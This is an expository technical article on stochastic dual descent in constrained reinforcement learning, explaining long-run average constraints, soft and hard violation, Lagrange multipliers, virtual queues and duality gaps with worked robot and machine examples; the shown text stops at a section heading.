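# Stochastic Dual Descent in Constrained Reinforcement Learning: How Multiplier Updates Keep Long-Run Average Constraints Satisfied

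## What does it mean to satisfy a constraint on average?

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's controller, learns by trial and error which actions bring in the most reward. Many tasks have requirements that are hard to express with a single reward. A security robot should patrol as much as possible, but it must also spend enough time at its charger and keep its energy use within a limit. Constrained reinforcement learning gives each such requirement its own reward and threshold. Stochastic dual descent handles these problems by attaching an adjustable weight, called the multiplier, to each constraint. It raises the weight when the constraint's recent rewards fall below the threshold and lowers it when they exceed the threshold. The method controls averages over time, but "on average" can mean several things, some much weaker than others.

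### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model of an agent in an uncertain environment is the Markov decision process. At each time step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and collects a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$. The environment then moves to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend only on $s_t$ and $a_t$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each available action in every state.

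Where a task has no natural end, the usual measure of a policy is its long-run average reward,

$$V(\pi) = \lim_{T \to \infty} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\frac{r(s_0, a_0) + r(s_1, a_1) + \dots + r(s_{T-1}, a_{T-1})}{T}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the expectation over all the random ways in which a run under $\pi$ can unfold. The limit does not always exist. Suppose the robot charges for 10 steps, works for 100, charges for 1,000, works for 10,000 and so on. Its running share of charging time then swings between about 9 and 91 percent for ever. Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives*, deal with such runs by using the lower limit, the lowest level to which the running average keeps returning. That is the cautious choice when a reward has to stay above a threshold.

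A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has several rewards in place of one. The agent maximises the long-run average of $r_0$, while the long-run average of every other reward $r_i$ must reach a threshold $c_i$:

$$\max_\pi V_0(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_i(\pi) \ge c_i, \quad i = 1, \dots, m.$$

For the security robot, let $r_0$ be 1 in each step it spends patrolling and 0 otherwise, let $r_1$ be 1 in each step it spends at the charger and 0 otherwise, and set $c_1 = 0.1$. The problem is then to patrol as much as possible while charging at least a tenth of the time.

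Every constraint here requires an average to be at least some threshold. A limit on a cost fits this form after a change of sign, because an average cost of at most $b$ is the same as an average negative cost of at least $-b$. If the motors may draw no more than 40 watts on average, the constraint reward is minus the power drawn and the threshold is $-40$. Much of the literature writes the limit directly on the cost, as *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) does.

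Many papers also replace the long-run average with a discounted sum, in which the reward at step $t$ is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, for some $\gamma$ slightly below 1. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) points out that a bound on the discounted cost does not necessarily enforce the same bound on the long-run average. For example, suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and a robot charges for its first eleven steps and never again. Its discounted share of charging time is $1 - 0.99^{11}$, or about 0.105, which meets the threshold of a tenth, but its long-run share is zero. The average-reward form avoids this problem, and the designer doesn't have to choose a discount factor or a final step. Yu and colleagues give wireless transmission as a typical use, where the controller minimises average power subject to a bound on average delay.

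### Four senses of satisfaction

Even with the long-run average fixed as the quantity of interest, "the robot satisfies the constraint" can be any of four statements:

- In expectation: $V_i(\pi) \ge c_i$, so the average over all possible runs meets the threshold.
- With probability one: the realised average $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_i(s_t, a_t)$ of the actual run ends up at or above $c_i$, except on a set of runs whose total probability is zero.
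- Within a bound after finitely many steps: the accumulated violation $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (c_i - r_i(s_t, a_t))$ stays below some known function of $T$.
- Always: a limit holds at every step, or within every episode.

For someone who owns only one robot, a guarantee in expectation is the weakest kind. Suppose the robot must also patrol at least 80 percent of the time, and it flips a fair coin on its first day to choose a policy that it then follows forever. If the coin lands heads, it charges 20 percent of the time, patrols 70 percent and stands idle for the rest. If it lands tails, the robot only patrols. The expected share of charging is 10 percent and the expected share of patrolling is 85 percent, so both constraints hold in expectation. But no single run satisfies both, because the robot patrols too little after heads and never charges after tails.

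Brázdil and colleagues give a starker version, in which the agent can stay in one state or move irreversibly to another, and each state gives a different one of two rewards. Choosing between the states with one coin flip at the start gives an expected average of 0.5 for each reward. But every run ends with averages of either 1 and 0 or 0 and 1, and no policy can avoid this because the agent can't go back. Whether this matters depends on who is using the average. Brázdil and colleagues describe a file server that gives a user a connection of 2,000 kB/s with probability 0.2 and one of 20 kB/s otherwise. The expected speed of 416 kB/s is a reasonable summary for the operator, who serves thousands of users, but no user gets a connection of that speed.

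In the robot example, the gap between the expectation and a single run comes from the policy's coin flip, but it can also come from the environment. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) analyses an example that Haviv published in 1996. With probability one half, the process enters a part of the state space where it visits "bad" states 20 percent of the time, whatever the agent does. Otherwise, it reaches a state where the agent has a choice, and the more rewarding option leads to bad states 10 percent of the time. The limit on the expected frequency of bad states is 12.5 percent. The more rewarding option respects that limit on its own, but the constraint forbids it because the expected frequency across both branches would be $0.5 \times (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.15$. The agent must therefore give up reward to compensate for a branch that, when it chooses,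 it already knows it did not enter.

The opposite can happen too. Chong and colleagues describe a person who must keep the expected frequency of being broke below 30 percent and who has a tiny chance of winning a lottery. If that chance is below one in eleven, the optimal plan after a win is to squander the money, because such an unlikely outcome barely changes the expected frequency. Requiring the constraint to hold with probability one rules this plan out, but in Haviv's example it rules out every policy, because half of all runs end in the 20 percent region whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues conclude that a constraint should cover only what the decisions can affect.

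For stochastic dual descent, the relevant guarantee is that the averages realised in a run meet their thresholds with probability one. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove this under certain assumptions in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, although they state the problem in expectation. Those assumptions have to exclude traps like Haviv's, where no method could guarantee this.

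A statement about the limit doesn't restrict what happens in any finite period. A robot that ignores its charger for a million steps and then charges exactly a tenth of the time satisfies the constraint with probability one, because the effect of the first million steps on the average shrinks to zero. An engineer who plans to run a system for a week would therefore want a bound on the accumulated violation. Yu and colleagues give an algorithm whose accumulated violation after $T$ steps is, with high probability, of order $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors and constants, the total shortfall is 100 after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million, so the shortfall per step drops from 0.01 to 0.001 even though the total grows.

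### Constraints that hold at every step or in every episode

"A tenth of the time" cannot hold at a single step, because at any moment the robot is either charging or not. Constraints on single steps suit quantities that are meaningful at a single instant, such as speed or distance from a wall. The survey by Wachi and colleagues covers seven formulations, including limits on an expected total, limits on a total that must hold with probability one, and limits that must hold with probability one at every step.

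The chance constraint, which requires the whole trajectory to stay safe with at least a set probability, falls between the expected total and the strict limit. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use it to train a drone to avoid collisions, and they stress that it is not equivalent to a limit on expected cumulative cost. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, so keeping the expected number below 0.01 keeps the chance of an accident below 1 percent. But a policy that enters the unsafe region in only 1 percent of episodes and stays there for 50 steps each time has an expected count of 0.5. A limit of 0.01 on the expected count would reject this policy, even though its accident rate is only 1 percent. Mestres and colleagues also contrast constrained training with safety filters,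 which leave the learned policy unchanged and enforce safety on its individual actions.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, work on limits that must hold in every episode. They point out that keeping a car in its lane on average can still end in catastrophe. Their method starts each episode with a safety budget and subtracts each cost as it occurs. The remaining budget becomes part of the state, so the policy can act more carefully as the budget runs down. Once the budget is negative, the task cost becomes infinite (in practice, a large number). This works because the costs are never negative, so a budget that falls below zero stays there, and limiting the total is the same as limiting the running total at every step. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, also add a scalar budget, arguing that policies that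 depend only on the current state are not sufficient for constraints of this type. They show how to compute and learn the smallest budget with which an agent can still act safely. With a long-run average constraint, by contrast, a robot that has charged too little this week can charge more next week, and its average will recover completely.

### Soft and hard violation

Whether later surpluses may pay for earlier shortfalls is also the difference between two ways of scoring a learning algorithm. Suppose the algorithm uses policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$, for $K$ episodes, and write $[z]_+$ for $z$ if $z$ is positive and for zero otherwise. In the notation used here, the definitions that Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, give are

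$$\text{soft violation} = \left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(c_i - V_i(\pi_k)\big)\right]_+, \qquad \text{hard violation} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[c_i - V_i(\pi_k)\big]_+ .$$

In the soft version surpluses offset shortfalls before anything is charged. In the hard version only shortfalls count. (In these episodic problems $V_i$ is the expected return of an episode; for the robot it can be the share of the episode spent charging.)

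Let the robot alternate between a policy that never charges and a policy that charges 20 percent of the time. Against the threshold of 0.1, the values of $c_1 - V_1(\pi_k)$ are

$$0.1,\; -0.1,\; 0.1,\; -0.1,\; \dots$$

After any even number of episodes, the soft violation is exactly zero. The hard violation is $0.05K$, which is 50 after a thousand episodes and grows without bound. Zhou and colleagues note that, in general, hard violation can grow linearly even when soft violation is zero. The reverse cannot occur, because the soft violation never exceeds the hard violation.

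The alternation is harmless for the robot, at least if the battery lasts two episodes, so soft violation is the right measure. Zhou and colleagues describe it as the standard notion for budgets and long-run averages. Soft violation is a poor measure where each breach does damage that later good behaviour cannot undo. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), who call hard violation "strong", give two examples in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*. In automated anaesthesia, a few severe breaches may harm a patient irreversibly, and in power grids, violations add up to mechanical or thermal stress.

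Algorithms that control hard violation cannot rely on surpluses to cancel violations. Zuo and colleagues tighten the thresholds by a safety margin that shrinks as the agent learns, which keeps the total hard violation nearly constant no matter how many episodes follow. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) changes the multiplier update to accumulate only positive estimated violations, so a good episode no longer cancels a bad one. Even a bound on hard violation does not guarantee safety in every episode. For example, a total of 100 after 10,000 episodes could include 1,000 episodes in which the robot does not charge at all.

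### Multipliers and the dual function

Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms maximise one reward and have no place for a constraint. The classical remedy is to fold the constraints into the reward. Give each constraint a nonnegative number $\lambda_i$, its multiplier, and define the weighted reward

$$r_\lambda = r_0 + \lambda_1 (r_1 - c_1) + \dots + \lambda_m (r_m - c_m).$$

Averages of sums are sums of averages, so the long-run average of the weighted reward is

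$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = V_0(\pi) + \lambda_1 \big(V_1(\pi) - c_1\big) + \dots + \lambda_m \big(V_m(\pi) - c_m\big),$$

which is the Lagrangian. The difference $V_i(\pi) - c_i$ is the surplus of policy $\pi$ on constraint $i$, and it is negative when the policy falls short. Chong and colleagues recall the usual reading of the multipliers as prices: $\lambda_i$ is the amount of main reward that one unit of constraint reward is worth.

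Once the multipliers are fixed, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. The states, actions and transition probabilities are unchanged, and the agent maximises the long-run average of a single reward per step, so any standard average-reward algorithm applies. Wachi and colleagues attribute the popularity of constraints on expected totals partly to the fact that these totals are sums of per-step terms. Limits on the probability of an accident are harder to split into per-step rewards.

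The robot example shows how the multiplier affects behaviour. If we again drop the patrolling threshold and ignore the state of the battery, the robot can choose freely at each step between patrolling and charging. With multiplier $\lambda$ on the charging constraint, it earns $1 - 0.1\lambda$ for a step of patrolling and $0.9\lambda$ for a step of charging. At $\lambda = 0.5$ these rewards are 0.95 and 0.45, so the best policy never charges, while at $\lambda = 2$ they are 0.8 and 1.8, so the best policy always charges. The two rewards are equal at $\lambda = 1$.

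The constant $c_i$ plays no part in that choice, because for fixed multipliers it shifts the reward of every action by the same amount. It does matter for the next definition. The dual function is the largest value that the Lagrangian can take for given multipliers,

$$d(\lambda) = \max_\pi \mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda).$$

A policy that meets all the thresholds has no negative surplus, so its Lagrangian is at least $V_0(\pi)$. So for any nonnegative multipliers, $d(\lambda)$ is at least the best average the constrained problem allows. For the robot, $d(\lambda)$ is the larger of $1 - 0.1\lambda$ and $0.9\lambda$. It equals 0.95 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 1.8 at $\lambda = 2$, and its minimum is 0.9, at $\lambda = 1$. The robot's best average under the constraint is also 0.9, which it gets by patrolling 90 percent of the time, so the lowest upper bound is exact in this example.

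Finding that minimum calls for a slope. The dual function is the maximum of functions that are linear in $\lambda$, one for each policy, and it is therefore convex but may have kinks, as the robot's has at $\lambda = 1$. At a kink there is no single slope, and the subgradient takes its place. A vector $g$ is a subgradient of $d$ at $\lambda$ if

$$d(\mu) \ge d(\lambda) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} g_i (\mu_i - \lambda_i) \quad \text{for all } \mu \ge 0,$$

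in other words, if the flat surface through the point $(\lambda, d(\lambda))$ with slope $g$ never rises above the function.

A maximising policy supplies such a vector at no extra cost. Let $\pi(\lambda)$ be any policy that attains the maximum at $\lambda$. At other multipliers $\mu$ this policy may no longer be the best, so $d(\mu)$ is at least

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi(\lambda), \mu) = d(\lambda) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} (\mu_i - \lambda_i)\big(V_i(\pi(\lambda)) - c_i\big).$$

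This is the inequality in the definition, with $g_i = V_i(\pi(\lambda)) - c_i$, so the surpluses of the maximising policy are a subgradient of the dual function. Below $\lambda = 1$ the robot never charges, and its surplus and the slope of the dual function are both $-0.1$. Above 1 it always charges, and both are 0.9. At $\lambda = 1$, where the dual function has a kink, every policy is a maximiser, and the subgradients are all the values from $-0.1$ to 0.9, including zero. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses the corresponding fact for a regularised dual function, which has an ordinary gradient equal to the surplus of the maximising policy.

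An agent can therefore estimate the slope of the dual function without knowing the transition probabilities or computing $d$. It runs the policy for a while, averages the constraint rewards it collects and subtracts the thresholds. Stochastic dual descent then moves the multipliers opposite to this estimate, so the robot's $\lambda$ rises after too little charging and falls after too much.

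## How does the multiplier update push an average back to its threshold?

The agent works in epochs of $T_0$ time steps. During epoch $k$ it holds the multipliers fixed at $\lambda_k$ and follows a policy $\pi(\lambda_k)$ that maximises the weighted reward for those multipliers. When the epoch ends, it changes each multiplier according to the constraint rewards it has just collected. In the form that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use, the update is

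$$\lambda_{i,k+1} = \big[\lambda_{i,k} - \eta\, g_{i,k}\big]_+, \qquad g_{i,k} = \frac{1}{T_0}\sum_{t=kT_0}^{(k+1)T_0-1}\big(r_i(s_t,a_t)-c_i\big).$$

Here $g_{i,k}$ is the sampled surplus, the amount by which the epoch's average of $r_i$ exceeded the threshold. The small positive step size $\eta$ sets how much the multiplier changes for a given surplus, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces a negative result with zero.

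Suppose the security robot uses epochs of 100 steps and $\eta = 0.5$, and its charging multiplier is 0.8. If it charges in only 4 of the 100 steps, the sampled surplus is $0.04 - 0.1 = -0.06$ and the multiplier rises to 0.83. If it charges in 25 steps, the surplus is 0.15 and the multiplier falls to 0.725. If the robot charges too little for enough epochs in a row, the multiplier rises past 1. Charging then becomes the higher-reward action, and the policy changes.

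The update cuts the multiplier off at zero because a negative multiplier would reduce the robot's weighted reward for every step at its charger. When the multiplier is zero, the constraint has no effect on the weighted reward until a new shortfall makes the multiplier positive again.

### Why a sampled surplus points the right way

The sampled surplus is an estimate of the long-run surplus $V_i(\pi(\lambda_k)) - c_i$. For a maximising policy, these long-run surpluses form a subgradient of the dual function. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues support this by citing Danskin's theorem, a general result about functions defined as a maximum over many others.

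Moving against a subgradient brings the multipliers closer to their best values if the step is short enough. Let $\lambda^*$ minimise the dual function, let $g$ be a subgradient at $\lambda$, and put $\mu = \lambda^*$ in the definition of a subgradient. This gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^m g_i(\lambda_i^* - \lambda_i) \le d(\lambda^*) - d(\lambda),$$

and the right-hand side is negative unless $\lambda$ is itself a minimiser. The direction $-g$ therefore makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the direction from $\lambda$ to $\lambda^*$, as Ribeiro (2012) points out in a review of resource allocation in wireless networks. A long step can still overshoot.

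An exact step would require the transition probabilities, just as in Ribeiro's wireless problems it would require an expectation over every possible channel condition. A sampled step needs only the conditions that occur. It will be wrong in individual epochs, but its expected value is correct as long as the epoch's average is an unbiased estimate of the long-run average, which Calvo-Fullana and colleagues assume in their main theorem. The estimate is unbiased if the state at the start of each epoch follows the policy's long-run distribution, but it can be biased if, say, the robot starts every epoch far from its charger.

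### The accounting inequality

The dual function explains why the rule is a reasonable way to search for good multipliers. The link between the multipliers and the realised averages is more elementary. Cutting a number off at zero can only raise it, so every update satisfies

$$\lambda_{i,k+1} \ge \lambda_{i,k} - \eta\, g_{i,k}.$$

Add up these inequalities for epochs $0$ to $K-1$. All the multipliers in between cancel, leaving

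$$\lambda_{i,K} \ge \lambda_{i,0} - \eta\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_{i,k}.$$

Now divide by $\eta K$ and rearrange:

$$c_i - \frac{1}{KT_0}\sum_{t=0}^{KT_0-1} r_i(s_t,a_t) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_{i,K}-\lambda_{i,0}}{\eta K}.$$

The left-hand side is the average shortfall over the first $K$ epochs. The right-hand side contains only the first and last multipliers, the step size and the number of epochs.

The derivation doesn't use probability, so the inequality holds on every run. It also holds after any number of epochs and for any way of choosing actions, including bad ones. If the robot never charges, its multiplier rises by $0.1\eta$ in each epoch, and the right-hand side and the average shortfall are both 0.1. So the inequality alone doesn't guarantee that the robot will ever charge enough. To prove that the constraint is met in the long run, it is enough to show that $\lambda_{i,K}/K$ tends to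 zero, because the right-hand side then tends to zero too, and the long-run average ends up at or above the threshold.

The average shortfall can shrink to zero even if the multiplier doesn't converge or stay bounded. If the multiplier grew like $\sqrt{K}$, the bound on the average shortfall would still shrink like $1/\sqrt{K}$. The bound fails to shrink to zero only if the multiplier grows in proportion to $K$. An unattainable threshold forces such growth, because if the average always stays at least $\delta$ below the threshold, the multiplier must rise by at least $\eta\delta$ per epoch on average. Proving that $\lambda_{i,K}/K$ tends to zero with probability one requires further assumptions, including the Slater condition that some policy exceeds every threshold by a fixed margin.

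The inequality also holds despite sampling noise, because the multiplier adds up the rewards that the agent actually collected. When chance lowers the realised average, it also raises the multiplier. If the updates used the exact surpluses $V_i(\pi(\lambda_k)) - c_i$ instead, the sum would reflect only the expected rewards, and a separate argument would have to connect these to the realised ones.

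### A machine that works or idles

In a simple example, a machine has one state and two actions. Working earns a reward of 1 and uses 1 unit of energy, while idling earns no reward and uses no energy. Average energy use may be at most 0.3, so the best possible average reward is also 0.3. To express this limit as a threshold, we define the constraint reward as minus the energy used and set $c_1 = -0.3$. The surplus is then $-0.7$ for a step of work and $0.3$ for a step of idling.

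With multiplier $\lambda$, the weighted reward is $1 - 0.7\lambda$ for working and $0.3\lambda$ for idling. The machine therefore works when $\lambda < 1$ and idles when $\lambda > 1$, and we assume it idles when the two rewards tie at $\lambda = 1$. The multiplier starts at $\lambda_0 = 0$. If each epoch lasts one step and $\eta = 0.1$, each step of work raises the multiplier by 0.07 and each step of idling lowers it by 0.03.

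The machine starts by working 14 times in a row, which brings $\lambda$ to 0.98. This is still below 1, so it works a 15th time and $\lambda$ reaches 1.05. Over the next ten steps, the multiplier takes the values

$$1.02,\; 0.99,\; 1.06,\; 1.03,\; 1.00,\; 0.97,\; 1.04,\; 1.01,\; 0.98,\; 1.05.$$

The three increases are steps of work and the seven decreases are steps of idling. The multiplier is back at 1.05, so the same ten steps repeat for ever, and the machine works exactly 30 percent of the time from then on. The running average recovers more slowly:

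| Step | Total cost | Cost allowed at 0.3 per step | Excess | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 18 | 7.5 | 10.5 | 0.72 |
| 105 | 42 | 31.5 | 10.5 | 0.40 |
| 1,005 | 312 | 301.5 | 10.5 | 0.310 |

At each of these steps, the excess equals $\lambda/\eta = 1.05/0.1 = 10.5$. The accounting inequality holds with equality because the update never takes the multiplier below zero, so the cut-off never applies. Between these steps, the excess varies with the multiplier, ranging from 9.7 to 10.6.

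The machine uses about 10 units too many at the start and never offsets them by using less later. Its average approaches 0.3 only because this excess is spread over more and more steps. This is enough to satisfy a limit on the long-run average, but not a fixed budget. The machine uses 312 units in the first 1,005 steps, so a battery that held 0.3 units for each of those steps, or 301.5 in total, would run out before the end.

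The example also shows that a single update can overshoot. The dual function is the larger of $1 - 0.7\lambda$ and $0.3\lambda$, with a minimum of 0.3 at $\lambda = 1$. The step from 0.98 to 1.05 crosses that minimum and raises the dual function slightly, from 0.314 to 0.315. With a constant step size, the updates keep overshooting forever, and the alternation between working and idling depends on this overshooting.

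### What the step size and the starting value change

The excess is roughly $1/\eta$, because the multiplier has to climb from 0 to 1 before the machine idles for the first time. Running the same machine with other step sizes gives:

| Step size $\eta$ | Steps of work before the first idling | Excess at that point | Long-run average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 143 | 100.1 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 15 | 10.5 | 0.30 |
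| 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.25 |

A larger step size brings the average cost down sooner. Reaching about 0.31 takes the machine around 10,000 steps with $\eta = 0.01$ but only around 1,000 with $\eta = 0.1$. The last row shows that too large a step size reduces the reward. With $\eta = 10$, one step of work raises the multiplier to 7, and three steps of idling lower it to 4, 1 and then 0, where the cut-off discards some allowance the machine could have used for more work. The machine stays within the limit, but it works one step in four instead of three in ten and so loses a sixth of the reward.

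Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give a general bound on this loss. If $|r_i - c_i|$ never exceeds $B$, the expected long-run average of the main reward is at most $\eta B^2/2$ below the best possible. For the machine, $B$ is 0.7, so the bound is 0.0245 at $\eta = 0.1$, where the actual loss is zero. At $\eta = 10$ the bound is 2.45, which is uninformative because the machine could not earn that much.

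The starting value matters because the accounting inequality subtracts $\lambda_0$. If the machine starts at $\lambda_0 = 1$ with $\eta = 0.1$, it enters its ten-step cycle at once. Its excess never rises above 0.6, and after ten steps the average cost is exactly 0.3. If it starts at $\lambda_0 = 2$, it idles for 34 steps before it first works, and its average cost stays below 0.3 for the whole run. It gives up about ten units of reward at the start, but the effect of this loss on the long-run average also shrinks to zero. A high starting multiplier therefore suits someone who cares more about avoiding early violations than about early reward.

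Bedi and Rajawat (2018), in *Network Resource Allocation via Stochastic Subgradient Descent*, analyse the same trade-off for resource allocation in networks. Their bound on the gap between the dual function and its minimum has a term from the starting point that shrinks like $1/(\eta t)$, a constant term proportional to $\eta$, and a random term that goes to zero. For a run of known length $T$, the bound is smallest at $\eta = 1/\sqrt{T}$, or 0.01 for 10,000 steps. They warn that minimising the bound may not give the fastest convergence in practice, and the machine does much better over 10,000 steps with a step size of 1 than with 0.01.

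One reason to prefer a constant step to a shrinking one is that conditions in a network can change abruptly, and a constant step lets the algorithm adapt without a restart. Suppose the reward for work doubles after step 1,005. The machine now works whenever $\lambda$ is below 2, so it works 14 times in a row, which raises the multiplier from 1.05 to 2.03, and then returns to working 30 percent of the time. The change adds another 9.8 units to the total excess.

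Bedi and Rajawat also cap the multipliers at a value much larger than the optimal multipliers. This large margin is essential because the accounting inequality relies on the cut-off at zero only raising a multiplier, whereas a cap lowers it. With a cap of 0.9, the machine's multiplier would never reach 1, so the machine would work forever, at an average cost of 1.

### The multiplier as a memory and as a queue

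Each multiplier summarizes the history of its constraint in one number. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that if it starts at zero and the cut-off never applies, the multiplier equals $\eta$ times the total deficit so far, counted in epochs. A policy based only on the current state can't account for whether the robot has charged enough this week. The multiplier supplies that information and, through the weighted reward, determines how the robot responds to it.

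When the cut-off does act, the memory becomes selective. Unrolling the update from $\lambda_{i,0} = 0$ gives

$$\frac{\lambda_{i,K}}{\eta} = \max_{0 \le j \le K}\; \sum_{k=j}^{K-1}\big(-g_{i,k}\big),$$

where the sum is zero for $j = K$. In other words, $\lambda_{i,K}/\eta$ is the largest total shortfall over any stretch of epochs that ends now. The multiplier forgets an old surplus once it has hit zero, but it keeps a shortfall until later surpluses cancel it.

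Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe this cut-off as a limit on the credit an agent gets for exceeding a threshold. Suppose a fault keeps the machine idle for its first 1,000 steps while the updates continue. Without the cut-off, the multiplier would fall to $-30$, and after the repair the machine would work 443 times in a row. The average cost would still be acceptable, but the user would see a long burst of spending. With the cut-off, the multiplier stays at zero during the fault, and the machine works 15 times before it settles into its cycle.

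Engineers who study communication networks arrived at the same update from queues. Dividing the multiplier by the step size, $Q_{i,k} = \lambda_{i,k}/\eta$, turns the rule into

$$Q_{i,k+1} = \big[Q_{i,k} + c_i - \bar r_{i,k}\big]_+,$$

where $\bar r_{i,k}$ is the epoch's average of $r_i$. This is how the length of a waiting line changes when $c_i$ units of work arrive and the server can handle $\bar r_{i,k}$ units. If the line grows more slowly than in proportion to time, the server must be keeping up with the arrivals on average. The queue is virtual because nothing actually waits in it. For the machine, each unit of energy spent is an arrival, the limit of 0.3 is the service in each step, and the backlog at step 15 is 10.5.

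*Queue Stability and Probability 1 Convergence via Lyapunov Optimization* (Neely, 2010) uses a virtual queue of this kind to enforce a limit on average power. The backlog grows by the amount of power used above the limit and shrinks by the amount left unused below it. The average power meets the limit with probability one if the queue is rate stable, meaning that its backlog divided by time tends to zero with probability one.

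This method uses a weight $V$ on the main objective instead of a step size. The controller minimises $V$ times the main cost plus each backlog times the violation of its constraint. Dividing this sum by $V$ shows that the backlog over $V$ acts as the multiplier and $1/V$ acts as the step size. Neely proves that the main cost comes within order $1/V$ of the optimum while the average backlog is of order $V$. The machine's excess follows the same pattern, at about 100, 10 and 1.4 for step sizes of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.

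Neely's 2011 tutorial, *Low Power Dynamic Scheduling for Computing Systems*, proves the accounting inequality for queues in three lines and applies it to a processor with two modes. The slow mode uses 1 unit of energy and 7 units of time per task, and the fast mode uses 3 units of energy and 4 of time. The processor must complete at least one task every 5 time units on average, using as little power as possible. The slow mode alone can't keep up. The fast mode, with a pause of one time unit after each task, uses an average power of 0.6. The optimal policy chooses the slow mode at random for a third of the tasks, with no pauses, and uses an average power of $7/15$, or about 0.4667.

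The queue-based controller uses no random numbers and is not given the fraction of one third. In a simulation of a million tasks with $V = 1$, it settled into a periodic schedule, used the slow mode for 33.334 percent of the tasks and averaged a power of 0.466661. Its rate was 0.199999 tasks per time unit, slightly below the required 0.2. The accounting inequality allows a small shortfall like this after a finite time. In a larger simulation with ten classes of tasks, the rate of the class that Neely plotted approached its requirement faster with $V = 0.05$ than with $V = 1$. Starting the queues with some backlog, which corresponds to starting the machine with a higher multiplier, can also speed up convergence.

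### The rule's origin in wireless networks

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues brought their version of the rule to reinforcement learning from wireless communication. In *Ergodic Stochastic Optimization Algorithms for Wireless Communication and Networking*, Ribeiro (2010) considers systems whose condition changes at random but whose goals concern long-term averages. For example, a transmitter must decide at every moment how much power to use on a channel whose strength fluctuates, subject to a limit on average power. Ribeiro's algorithms observe the current condition and choose an allocation without needing the probabilities of the different conditions.

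The 2012 review sets out the method in three steps. First, the controller observes the channel and chooses the allocation that maximises the Lagrangian for the current multipliers. It then computes each constraint's surplus for that allocation. Finally, it moves each multiplier in the opposite direction to its surplus, setting any negative result to zero. With probability one, a constant step size $\eta$ gives realised averages that satisfy the constraints and an average allocation whose utility is within $\eta S^2/2$ of the optimum, where $S^2$ bounds the expected squared length of the vector of sampled surpluses.

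Given this guarantee, Ribeiro counts a procedure as a solution if it generates a sequence of allocations with the right averages, even if the allocation for a given channel condition keeps changing with the multipliers. Normally, a solution would be a function that assigns the best allocation to each channel condition.

The review tests this on a simulated access point that sends data to 16 nodes, one at a time. Average power may be at most 3. The nodes' channels fluctuate at random, and the strongest four are on average four times as strong as the weakest four. The objective is the sum of the logarithms of the nodes' average data rates, which discourages the access point from neglecting nodes with weak channels. The power limit has one multiplier, and each node has its own. A node's multiplier rises when the access point accepts data for that node faster than it transmits it, so the multiplier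 behaves like a scaled queue of unsent data.

With a step size of 0.1, neither the multipliers nor the momentary data rates converged, but the average rates did. A node with a weak channel had a higher multiplier than one with a strong channel, which improved its chances of being served. The total utility began above the optimum and fell towards it. It could exceed the optimum at first because the early averages violated the constraints, just as the machine earns more than 0.3 per step while it exceeds its limit. Over time, the averages came to satisfy both the power limit and the rate constraints.

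The wireless problem is easier than a constrained Markov decision process in one respect. The review assumes that each channel condition is drawn independently of the past, so today's allocation doesn't affect tomorrow's channel, and the controller can maximise the Lagrangian one moment at a time. By contrast, a robot that drives away from its charger changes which actions will be useful later, so it has to maximise a long-run average. It also needs an epoch of experience to estimate how far its current policy falls short of its thresholds.

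## When does replacing constraints by multipliers lose nothing?

The machine's best average reward under its energy limit is 0.3, and the minimum of its dual function is also 0.3. Dual descent moves the multipliers towards the minimum of the dual function, which helps only if that minimum equals the best reward the constraints allow.

Let $P^\star$ be the best long-run average of $r_0$ among policies that meet every threshold, and let $D^\star$ be the smallest value of $d(\lambda)$ over nonnegative multipliers. Every value of the dual function is at least $P^\star$, so $D^\star \ge P^\star$. This inequality, called weak duality, holds for every constrained problem. The difference $D^\star - P^\star$ is the duality gap, and strong duality means the gap is zero.

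A gap appears if an installer must set the machine permanently either to work or to idle. Only idling respects the limit of 0.3, so $P^\star = 0$. The dual function stays the same, because for every multiplier, one of the two settings already maximises the weighted reward. Its minimum is still 0.3, at $\lambda = 1$. An engineer who took that minimum as the achievable reward would expect 0.3 and get 0. The multiplier of 1 would also be wrong as a one-for-one exchange rate between energy and reward, because the installer can't trade small amounts of one for the other.

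For an energy limit $b$ between 0 and 1, a machine that can choose afresh at each step can earn at most $b$, so its best reward plotted against $b$ is a straight line. With a permanent setting, the best reward is 0 for every $b$ below 1 and jumps to 1 at $b = 1$. The gap arises because the minimum of the dual function, plotted against $b$, is the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the best-reward curve, which is the same straight line in both cases. If the best-reward curve is already concave, there is no gap.

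### Occupancy measures and the linear program

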